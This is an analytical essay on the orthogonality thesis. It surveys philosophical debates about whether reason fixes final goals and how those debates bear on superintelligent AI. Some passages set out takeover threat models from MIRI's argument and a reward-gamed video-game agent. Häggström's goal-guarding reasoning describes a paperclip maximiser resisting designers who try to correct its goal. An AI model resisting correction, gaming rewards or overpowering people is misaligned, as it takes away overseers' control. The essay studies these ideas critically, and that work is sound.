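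Another gap is that a designer who wants G to happen doesn't need to create anything that wants G for its own sake. The designer might get paperclips from a machine that wants something else, much as employers get work from people who want wages. Armstrong avoids this problem by using an informal definition, under which an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that makes paperclips wherever it starts therefore has making paperclips as a goal, whatever its inner workings. This definition is good enough for predicting what the machine will do, but it doesn't answer Müller and Cannon's question of whether an agent able to reflect on its goals would keep such a goal.

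The list still poses a challenge to opponents of the thesis. If a million years of well-funded engineering would fail, they need to explain what would make it fail.

Armstrong makes a better argument later in the paper by assembling the agent from parts. An "oracle" is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone made a certain decision. Suppose we connect an oracle to an AI of human ability that has goal G. This AI asks the oracle where each of its options would lead and picks the one that best achieves G. The combined system is a superintelligent agent with goal G.

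An opponent of this argument has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that the oracle wouldn't cooperate. Someone who thinks high intelligence includes moral judgement might well say the oracle would see what the questions were for and refuse to answer. But every superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions, so the opponent must explain why nobody could separate that skill from moral judgement and put it to other uses, which seems hard.

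Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that humans might build. They might all end up with one of a small set of goals, which he calls convergence, or some large categories of goals might be out of reach, which he calls incompleteness. He considers convergence very unlikely because it would have to happen even if the builders knew about it and did everything they could to prevent it. He admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would also be enough to refute the thesis. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it.

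### Weak and strong orthogonality

Yudkowsky's best-known argument uses a bribe instead of Armstrong's threat. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about AI, describes aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. We would also remember to grow food and eat it, because we would make few paperclips if we were starving. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question whose answer doesn't depend on why someone is asking. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same question and act on the answer.

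In its weak form, Yudkowsky's thesis is that, since people could work out how to make paperclips, there could be an agent whose final goal is to make them. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or defective, and that it would be no harder to make than the difficulty of the goal itself implies. Both forms exclude goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

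Suppose a paperclip maximiser could work only if it had a blind spot about how pointless paperclips are. The weak form would be true, because the agent would exist, but the strong form would be false, because a superintelligence that made paperclips for the aliens' money wouldn't need the blind spot and so could be smarter. Arbital also accepts that it would count against the thesis if it were especially hard for an agent to keep pursuing a goal, or to design a successor that shared it. Armstrong's unlimited designer has a similar task, designing an agent that shares its goal, and his thought experiment assumes that this isn't especially hard.

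The number of possible minds gives little support to the strong form of the thesis. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible descriptions, and it would be surprising if none of those minds wanted paperclips. By the same reasoning, some of them believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but that error might badly handicap them. Arbital grants that, to a sceptic, this argument supports only an "ultraweak" version of the thesis. It replies that the analogy with arithmetic fails for the idealised agents that researchers have specified mathematically. Those designs can take any utility function without getting worse at prediction, whereas there is no obvious way to make an otherwise effective design that lets its maker choose what 2 + 2 equals.

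Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, suggests measuring the strong form by the length of an agent's code:

length of agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant

Suppose the code for intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits and connecting it to a goal takes a constant 100 bits. If the goal of making paperclips takes 1,000 bits, the whole agent takes about 1,001,100. If the goal is instead a detailed account of human welfare that takes 50,000 bits, the agent takes about 1,050,100. The second agent is longer only because its goal is longer. Strong orthogonality therefore doesn't imply that all goals are equally easy to produce. If real methods of making minds favour short programs, they will favour simple goals.

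The equation could fail in either direction. An agent's code would be longer than the sum if it needed extra code, like the blind spot in the earlier example, to stop the agent from abandoning its goal. This can't happen if there is an efficient planner with an empty slot for the goal, because a programmer could write the planner and the goal separately and join them. The agent's code would be shorter than the sum if its goal could reuse parts of its intelligence. For example, the goal of gaining knowledge might add only a few bits to a planner that already has a detailed concept of knowledge. Taylor argues that this sharing makes some pairings of intelligence and goal more natural than others, which contradicts strong orthogonality.

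She also doubts that realistic agents have such a slot. Ideal agents have one, but only because they have the computing power to calculate everything exactly. An agent with limited power has to take shortcuts, and these may mix its beliefs with its values. Arbital points out that by early 2017 researchers had designed agents that needed less computing power and could reflect on themselves, and all these designs still allowed any utility function. But their running time grew far too fast to be practical. So the ideal designs are decent evidence for the weak form and leave the strong form open. Code length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a short program can be very hard to find.

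Humans might not benefit if strong orthogonality is false. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a significant chance that only certain goals would be stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. He thought human-friendly goals might not be among them.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The most common complaint about the thesis is that people defend a claim about what is possible and then draw conclusions about what is likely. It is easy to defend the claim that a superintelligence with terrible goals could exist, but harder to show that there's a substantial chance of somebody building one. Some people even treat an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, almost none of which are compatible with human survival. The thesis's name encourages this, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

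The complaint is correct about the logic. A baker could put salt in every cake instead of sugar, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how many cakes are salty. Bakers use sugar because they want to sell cakes, and AI developers mostly want their systems to be useful and not to kill anyone. If developers can give their systems the goals they intend, intelligence and decent goals could go together very reliably in practice, even though other pairings remain possible.

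Defenders reply that the thesis was meant only to rebut the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the thesis implies nothing about how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. The supplement describes aliens who care about having a prime number of stones in their nests, and argues that getting smarter wouldn't make them realise they should care about something else. Armstrong likewise says the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

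This reply is fair, and some people have held the view it rebuts. Armstrong cites András Kornai, who started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's work in thinking about AI morality. Gewirth had argued that consistency requires every agent to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. But the reply also limits the thesis to removing one reason for expecting a superintelligence to be safe. The thesis gives no estimate of how dangerous one would be.

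Recent writers disagree about what the thesis says. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes it to assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values, and calls scenarios based on it highly unrealistic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean only that being good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible but doubts that realistic training and competition would produce one that lasted. Someone could consistently accept the second, weaker reading and both criticisms.

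### What MIRI's argument adds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, draws a far stronger conclusion than the thesis alone could support. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods can be expected to cause human extinction. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon.

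The orthogonality thesis has only a small part in this argument. MIRI comes closest to it in the remark that "docility and goal agreement don't come for free" as AI systems become more capable. A system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. Most of the argument rests on further premises:

- AI will not stop at human-level ability. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without seeing any human games, far surpassed every human player in three days.
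- A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals persistently, because solving long and difficult problems requires it to keep adapting its plans until it succeeds.
- Its goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, and they can test behaviour much more easily than they can check what a system is aiming at.
- Most wrong goals would be disastrous for humans, because more resources and control help with almost any goal.
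- A superintelligence would be able to defeat us.

The premise that an AI's goals will be wrong makes the danger probable rather than just possible. MIRI supports this premise with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that once led them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similarly unpredictable stand-ins for what developers wanted.

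MIRI also says that most possible goals would be very bad for us, and compares them to losing lottery tickets. The number of losing tickets matters only if the draw is fairly random, and developers are trying hard to pick a winning one. The comparison therefore depends on MIRI's claim that developers can't yet control which goals an AI ends up with. If they learned to do so, the orthogonality thesis would be just as true as before, but this argument that AI will cause extinction would fail.

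MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists orthogonality, the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, and the usefulness of power for almost any goal as separate sources of danger. It still treats a safe superintelligence as possible. It guesses that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work. The orthogonality thesis also supports that hope, because it allows for a superintelligence that cares about people.

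## Whether reason can choose final goals

A superintelligence built to make paperclips might think about what is worth doing and conclude that making paperclips isn't. This would protect people only if reasoning can reach conclusions about final goals and those conclusions change what the machine tries to do. Philosophers have argued over both points for almost three centuries, mostly with humans in mind.

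### Hume's two arguments

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that reason alone cannot motivate us to pursue a goal. He thought reasoning either works out abstract relations, as in mathematics, or finds out what causes what. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay off a debt. The arithmetic gives him the sum but doesn't create his desire to know it. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't motivate us if we care about neither. Hume concluded that reasoning can direct an impulse but can't produce one. Nor can it oppose a desire, because only a contrary impulse could do that. He therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", where "passions" means desires and emotions.

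Hume's other argument is that passions can't contradict reason because they can't be true or false. We use reason to discover what is true or false, and only something that represents the world can be either. Hume thought that a passion doesn't represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He allowed that we can loosely call a passion unreasonable if it depends on a false belief, or if the person chooses means that won't work. Someone who longs for a fruit because they expect it to be delicious will stop longing for it once they learn otherwise. But without such a mistake, he thought, no preference is contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

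The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept as it stands, since people are usually angry with someone about something. Humeans can make the point better by contrasting intentions with beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the example of intending to go shopping on Wednesday. Discovering that you haven't gone shopping yet is no reason to drop the intention, whereas discovering that it isn't raining is a reason to drop the belief that it is. An intention is like an architect's blueprint, while a belief is like a sketch of a finished building, which is wrong if it doesn't match the building. If final goals are like intentions in this respect, no fact about the world can prove them false.

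Hume also explained why people often feel that reason and desire fight each other. Some desires, such as kindness to children or a general wish for good things, disturb the mind so little that we mistake them for reason. On his account, someone who resists an urge for revenge is obeying a calmer desire.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argued that Hume's doubt that reason can motivate action depends on a doubt about whether reasoning can reach conclusions about what to do. If it can't, there are no such conclusions for it to move anyone to act on, but if it can, nothing in Hume shows that a rational agent would fail to act on them. So the question of whether we can reason about final goals comes first.

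### Making a vague goal specific

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962). One reason to agree with him is that most people's important goals are vague. They want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without knowing exactly what either would require, and they can't start looking for means until they decide.

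A nurse who wants a good life is offered a job running a hospital department in another city. She can't calculate whether to accept, because she doesn't yet have a definite idea of what a good life would be. She first supposes it means rising as high as she can in her profession, but by that standard her best year was one she remembers as miserable. She then tries "useful work near the people I love". This fits what she admires in others and her promise to look after her sick father, but it seems to mean she should never move, which she doesn't believe. So she qualifies it, deciding that a good life includes seeing her father every week while he is ill. The new job is five hours away, so she turns it down. Her goal is now definite enough to plan for, and she looks for ways to do more teaching on her own ward.

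Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes things that cause an end from things that are part of it, so that having them already partly achieves it. A cloak causes warmth, whereas seeing her father is part of a woman's good life. Wiggins thinks Aristotle's phrase for what we deliberate about, "toward the end", covers both. If so, Aristotle and Kolnai may not have disagreed much.

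The nurse didn't deduce her answer, because the words "a good life" don't entail weekly visits. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls what she did specification and presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. Specification is possible because our goals and norms don't have to hold without exception, so we can qualify them as we go. One worry is that she could have specified her goal however she liked. Richardson had already raised this in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, where he noted that a person's other ends bear on how best to specify any one of them. The nurse rejected her first answer because it clashed with her own view of her past and because keeping it would have meant ignoring a promise.

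A Humean can grant nearly all of this. The nurse began with several desires, including one for a good life, and thinking showed her how they could fit together. The encyclopedia notes that Humeans already allow us to criticise one desire by reference to the rest, for example when a taste for leisure gets in the way of a career that matters more to us. But a Humean denies that the same reasoning would persuade someone who started with quite different desires. Wiggins attributes to Aristotle the view that we want good things because we think them good, rather than thinking them good because we want them. The nurse's deliberation looks much the same whichever is true, so her case can't settle the matter.

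Specification also has to start from goals the agent already has. A paperclip maximiser might have to decide whether plastic paperclips count, but no more precise definition of "paperclip" would turn its goal into concern for people, and it has no other final goals to check its answer against.

### Judging a goal by what it costs

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that we should judge goals by what happens when we pursue them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* explains his view with the example of someone who eats ice cream out of habit and finds that it gives her a stomach ache. At first she just likes ice cream, which Dewey called valuing. Then she has to ask whether to go on eating it, which he called evaluation. She could give it up, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. After imagining what each option would be like, including the pills'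 side effects and the substitute's taste, she chooses the lactose-free ice cream. Her goal has changed as well as her plan, since she now wants something different and knows why.

Dewey held that a value judgement is a prediction that if we act in a certain way, we will value the results. He thought we can therefore test value judgements much as we test scientific hypotheses, and that we should hold even the best ones provisionally. He had little patience with philosophers who tried to prove by argument alone that something was good.

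This account fits ordinary life well, because people often learn what a goal is worth only when they find out what pursuing it involves. A Humean can accept it too. The woman learned by reasoning that ice cream caused her stomach aches, which she already disliked. A Humean can even agree that experience changed what she likes for its own sake, since Hume said only that reason alone doesn't set final goals, not that they stay fixed.

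Dewey's test is limited because its result depends on what the agent values at the end of it. Knowing the consequences of a plan gives someone a reason to revise it only if they mind those consequences. McKinsey, for example, agreed not to contest that it knew the dangers of OxyContin when it advised Purdue on sales. Dewey also had a broader standard, that we make moral progress by responding to the widest consequences for everyone. But he thought children learn to take account of other people because their parents respond to some of their demands and resist others. That is a good explanation of how humans come to care about each other, though it gives no reason to think that a mind with a different history would do the same.

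### Korsgaard on means and ends

Many people who agree with Hume about final goals still think that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends. For example, someone seems irrational if they want to keep a tooth, know that this requires a dentist, and never make an appointment. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued that this can't be reason's only requirement. She claimed that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless something requires us to have certain ends.

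Part of Korsgaard's case is that a real requirement must be possible to break. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard (1999) describes someone who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it is vodka. This person has made a factual mistake, but there is nothing wrong with their will. If every failure to take the means to an end were a mistake like this, or else showed that the person didn't really want the end, nobody could violate the principle that we ought to take the means to our ends. Telling someone that they ought to see a dentist would only be a prediction that they would go if they understood the facts. Donald Hubin, in *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, reports the complaint that Humeans are like a king in an Antoine de Saint-Exupéry story who commands only what would happen anyway.

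If the means-end principle is a real requirement of reason, it applies to people whether or not they want to follow it. The Humean has accepted one requirement that doesn't come from desire, and needs to explain why there can't be others. The Humean also needs to explain where this requirement gets its force. Suppose someone decides, for no reason, to count the blades of grass in a park, and needs a magnifying glass to do it. If the decision alone gave them a reason to buy one, people could create reasons out of nothing by adopting pointless goals. Richard Chappell's blog post *Hypothetical imperatives* (2010) argues that means can only inherit worth from ends that already have some. He calls a theory that has only means-end principles "no more productive than an irrigation system without any water".

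The usual reply is to change what the principle demands. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, considers a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary and can get one only by stealing it. There are two ways to read the principle:

- Narrow: if you intend the end, you ought to take the means.
- Wide: you ought either to take the means or to give up the end.

On the narrow reading, the man ought to steal the ring, which can't be right. On the wide reading, he may give up on the ring instead, and the grass counter may stop counting. The wide reading requires only that our intentions be consistent with each other, so it doesn't depend on any end being worthwhile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most Humeans accept consistency requirements of this kind. They then have to explain why anyone should care about being consistent if it gets them nothing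 they have reason to want.

Finlay goes further and denies that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and he thinks Hume would have agreed. He argues that a requirement of reason must be possible to break and evidently reasonable, and that no version of this principle is both. Even on the wide reading, it can't apply to everything we desire. Someone might value world peace but believe that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve it, and it would be absurd to demand that they stop valuing peace. If the principle applies only to ends we actively pursue, it seems impossible to break, since someone who takes no steps towards an end isn't pursuing it.

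Korsgaard's argument is a bigger problem for Humeans who want reason to balance all of a person's desires. Getting the most satisfaction overall usually means frustrating some desires, perhaps very strong ones, and the instrumental principle doesn't determine which ones to frustrate. Korsgaard concludes that "satisfy your desires as much as possible" is itself a view about what is good, though people mistake it for a neutral rule. This seems right, and it also applies to the Humean account of the nurse if, on that account, she aims for the best overall fit among her desires.

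Even if Korsgaard is entirely right, that would not make a paperclip maximiser harmless. On her view, the machine has no real reason to collect wire unless some ends are required of it, but it could still collect the wire, just as a chess program finds strong moves without being obliged to. Her conclusion that some ends must be required also does not establish which ones. She thinks that the authority of reason comes from an agent's autonomy, its capacity to govern itself, and deriving concern for human beings from autonomy takes much more argument.

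### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man to show that a preference can be irrational even when it involves no mistake about the facts. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except for those that will happen on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

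Parfit imagines a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, though he does mind it once Tuesday comes. Suppose an operation would cause him 90 units of pain on Tuesday or 5 on Wednesday. Planning on Sunday, he counts these as 0 and 5 and books the Tuesday appointment. If he is a good planner, he also foresees that he will try to cancel on Tuesday morning, and he makes sure he can't. Parfit says he is irrational, because the fact that the pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Bostrom takes no side on this and says only that the man's planning could be impeccable, so he could be very intelligent in the sense that matters for the orthogonality thesis.

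Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her defence and replies to it. Street distinguishes two ways of imagining him. If his preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's story, he is like two people at war. His earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot. It is unclear whether his earlier self is irrational or just cruel to someone who is almost a different agent.

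In the other version, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street argues that if we picture this in detail, he no longer seems so irrational. He might be like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him, and perhaps he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. It would then be quite sensible for him to plan the operation for a Tuesday.

Chappell replies that this changes the example. If someone locked Street's character in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preference follows a real difference in what pain is like for him, whereas Parfit's man cares about the day itself. To separate the two, Chappell imagines offering the character either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday, which a machine would make him experience in full, if necessary by making him believe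 that it is Wednesday. Choosing Wednesday would show that he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chose Tuesday, he could no longer defend his preference by saying that pain doesn't bother him that day, which is what made him seem reasonable.

This is a good reply to the comparison with the monk. But Chappell acknowledges that his conclusion, that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as ever, rests on intuition. Street's defenders could say that our intuitions come from human lives, in which nobody has ever had such a preference, and that an agent this strange might have no reason of its own to change. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

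Who is right matters less for whether intelligence and goals can be separated. Parfit thinks the man is missing a reason even though he knows every relevant fact. On that view, a competent planner can have an irrational preference, and getting better at planning won't correct it. So someone can believe in objective reasons, as Parfit did, and still accept Bostrom's thesis.

### From moral facts to a moral superintelligence

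Even if reasoning can reach conclusions about final goals, an agent might ignore them. Häggström, whose doubts about general intelligence came up earlier, put together an argument in 2018 that a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
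3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it (motivational internalism).
4. Therefore a superintelligence would have some motivation to act morally.

Many specialists accept each of the premises. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

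The argument depends mainly on internalism. Without it, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and not be motivated by any of them. Even if internalism is true, it follows only that the superintelligence would have some motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh. People often act against their own judgement, for example by reading another hour of a mystery novel when they think they should be working. Many internalists therefore hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

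A looser version appeared in a 2023 forum post whose author puts the chance that moral realism is true at about 85%. According to the post, a fully rational version of Parfit's man would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, a vastly intelligent machine would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its goal. The author argues that the machine would have to learn a great deal of mathematics to take over the world, and that if it could discover those abstract truths, it could discover moral ones too. The author is not certain of this, giving the orthogonality thesis about even odds of being true, and still puts the chance that AI ends humanity at roughly 8%.

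The argument depends on the premise that a very intelligent machine would be fully rational, where being fully rational includes caring about the right things. Moral realism can't establish this premise, because it is exactly what Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree about. The support offered for it is that abilities tend to come together, so a machine that reasons well about every other subject should reason well about goals, just as we would expect it to accept evolution. This is a fair point about what is likely, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make fewer if it gets its sums wrong, but may make more if it ignores a moral truth. It needs to know what people believe about morality in order to predict their behavior, but it can do that without knowing which of those beliefs are true.

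The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related objection, that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis as a claim about practice can't regard knowledge and education as ways of making people morally better. Dung also reports Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception. Aaronson accepts that a machine could master all of moral philosophy in order to deceive us without ever questioning its own goal, but he denies that this is obvious.

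The historical evidence is confounded by other factors. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews whom the regime had forced out of their jobs, and they did not need great intelligence to oppose it. A Humean can also consistently believe that education improves people, by teaching them facts that bear on feelings they already have. Someone with a little sympathy for strangers will probably care more about slavery after learning what it was like to be a slave. Education might do nothing for a mind without those feelings. Aaronson's point is stronger as a reminder that real minds start with particular concerns. If a machine started with something like human concerns, learning more might well improve it.

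### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Dung answers both arguments for expecting a superintelligence to be moral. One is that moral reasoning comes with intelligence, which Müller and Cannon support and the philosopher Peter Railton defended in 2020. Railton suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation depend on each other, and he pointed to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral responses without damaging its general intelligence.

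Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, not moral reasoning. Like Bostrom in 2003, he thinks a superintelligence could excel at ethics while wanting only paperclips. It would normally have no reason to change that goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. This is a sound reply to anyone who infers good goals from skill at ethics. It is less clear that it answers Railton, who was talking about being appropriately responsive to ethical considerations, which could mean more than giving correct answers. Dung's better point against Railton is that Railton's claim is about how minds are likely to develop, so it would make an immoral superintelligence improbable but not impossible.

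Dung's reply to the argument from internalism depends on what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person exists, but says that they can't sincerely judge that killing is wrong. On this view, the professor uses moral words without fully meaning them, or lacks the concepts that the words express. So if a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

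The argument therefore needs "moral judgement" to mean two things at once. If it means being able to tell right from wrong, a superintelligence would surely be good at it, but the professor is good at it too and doesn't care. If it means a judgement that brings motivation with it, premise 3 is true by definition, but intelligence may not be enough to produce such judgements, which puts premise 2 in doubt. Someone could defend the argument by showing that intelligence does produce them, but that would require evidence about minds, not just a definition of moral judgement.

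Bostrom replies to moral realists that an excellent planner might lack the faculty for grasping moral facts. His reply doesn't depend on what moral words mean, and it works even if anyone who fully understood those facts would be moved by them. Similarly, a colour-blind physicist can know everything about wavelengths and predict which paints other people will call red without seeing red as they do.

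Refusing to call such an agent superintelligent wouldn't make it any less powerful. A more promising realist answer is that the agent can't lack the faculty, because we use it to think about anything at all. The encyclopedia describes a similar argument. When we change our minds because of evidence, we are responding to a reason for belief. If reflecting on reasons can change our beliefs without help from a prior desire, perhaps it can change our intentions in the same way. An agent that responded to every reason for belief but to no moral reason would then be much stranger than the colour-blind physicist, and we would need to explain how it came to be like that.

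One explanation is that accurate beliefs help with almost any goal, so any process that makes good planners will make them sensitive to evidence. It will make them sensitive to moral reasons only if that also helps, or if the same mechanism happens to produce both sensitivities. Whether one mechanism produces both is an open question about minds that metaethics alone can't answer. Corabi (2017) argues in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* that there is also a realistic possibility that a superintelligence would adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act at all.

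Dung thinks opponents of the orthogonality thesis should try to show that an agent must have certain final goals before it can acquire certain abilities. Current training methods give some reason to doubt this. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system to maximise a reward that they specify, and Dung notes that almost any reward will do as long as it isn't too rare. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely, which takes skill but has nothing to do with playing the game properly. Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any reward to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If only some rewards could produce those abilities, that would limit the goals such a system could have.

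## Whether a capable agent would revise its own goals

Müller and Cannon's doubts about the paperclip maximiser are part of a broader complaint. They think the usual argument for existential risk from AI relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". With the meanings marked, the argument as Müller and Cannon reconstruct it is roughly:

1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
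2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any final goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 1 is about general intelligence escaping our control and premise 2 is only about instrumental intelligence. General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but premise 2 would then cover only part of the machine's mind. Another part might stop the machine from pursuing some goals, just as a driver might refuse to go somewhere the engine could take the car.

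### One meaning for both premises

The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout. If it means general intelligence, Müller and Cannon see four ways to defend the claim that a generally intelligent agent could have any goal. The agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, it might be able to but never do so, it might reflect on them but never revise them, or it might revise them but carry on acting as before. They find all four implausible, because people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones.

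Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go already beat every human player, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power and a secure electricity supply would help it win. Müller and Cannon argue that to work this out, the computer has to look beyond the game and consider what else affects its chances of winning. People also look beyond the game when they let a child win because the point of playing is for both players to enjoy it. A machine that can do this seems to have something close to general intelligence.

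Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo whose only goal is to win. On the usual account, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances. But apparently it could never realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why its reasoning should stop short of its own goal, and call this limit "arbitrary".

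They accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. MIRI's longer argument has premises that their version leaves out, but it too depends on the machine keeping a bad goal after becoming able to think about that goal.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström considers each of the four possibilities. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do everything that people can. It would think about its instrumental goals a great deal, because choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. How often it would think about its final goal is less clear, and may depend on its design. People find it useful to reflect on their lives and seem to do so more than other animals, which is slight evidence that a cleverer mind would do it even more. He rules out a machine that revises its goals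 and then ignores the new ones, because in AI theory a machine's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would rarely or never revise its final goal outside a few special situations.

Häggström also rejects the distinction behind the complaint. He argues that even when a paperclip maximiser considers giving up paperclips, it does so to get more paperclips. If all intelligence is instrumental in this way, both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense and the argument is valid again. This seems too quick, because an ability that an agent uses to serve its goal may also be able to do other things. For example, a company may hire an auditor to increase its profits, and the auditor may then report that the company's main business is a fraud.

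He gives a better answer when he distinguishes considering a proposition from accepting it. The Go player can consider the proposition that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, but it won't necessarily accept this, because intelligence also helps an agent reject what is false. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave its number of wins unchanged, the proposition is false by its standard, and a more intelligent machine would be better at seeing that.

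We could judge actions by a standard that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as the number of times someone breaks one of the Ten Commandments. Häggström thinks the machine would readily agree that killing everyone breaks them, but would do it anyway because its goal is to win at Go. So it can have all the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list, but only those that affect its chances of winning will change what it does. This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, unless there are moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them. Häggström doubts that such truths exist, but says most of his reasoning would fail if they did.

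### How goal guarding works

Häggström expects few revisions because of goal guarding, an agent's resistance to changes in its final goals. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals.
2. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so the only standard it has is the number of paperclips.
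3. It predicts what would happen in each case. If it keeps its goal, it might make a billion paperclips. If it switches, its future self would look after forests and make perhaps a thousand, for the paperwork.
4. A billion is more than a thousand, so it keeps its goal.

In this comparison, the machine gives no weight to the forests or to the fact that its future self would be glad of the change. The same calculation gives it a reason to stop people from changing its goal, including designers who realize they made a mistake.

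The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't rise above that goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a goal worthier by some deeper measure. He admits that this answer is a little circular, since it assumes that a stable goal of maximising paperclips is possible, which is part of what he is defending.

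Häggström thinks people change their goals so easily because they are confused about what they ultimately want, if they have final goals at all. Someone who gives up counting grains of sand, for example, presumably also wants company, comfort and some sense of purpose, and counting sand provides little of these. Häggström compares the paperclip maximiser to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. If he is right about people, we can infer little about a machine with one clear goal from how often people change their minds. For the same reason, arguments about such a machine may have little bearing on one that is more like a person.

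### Instrumental convergence

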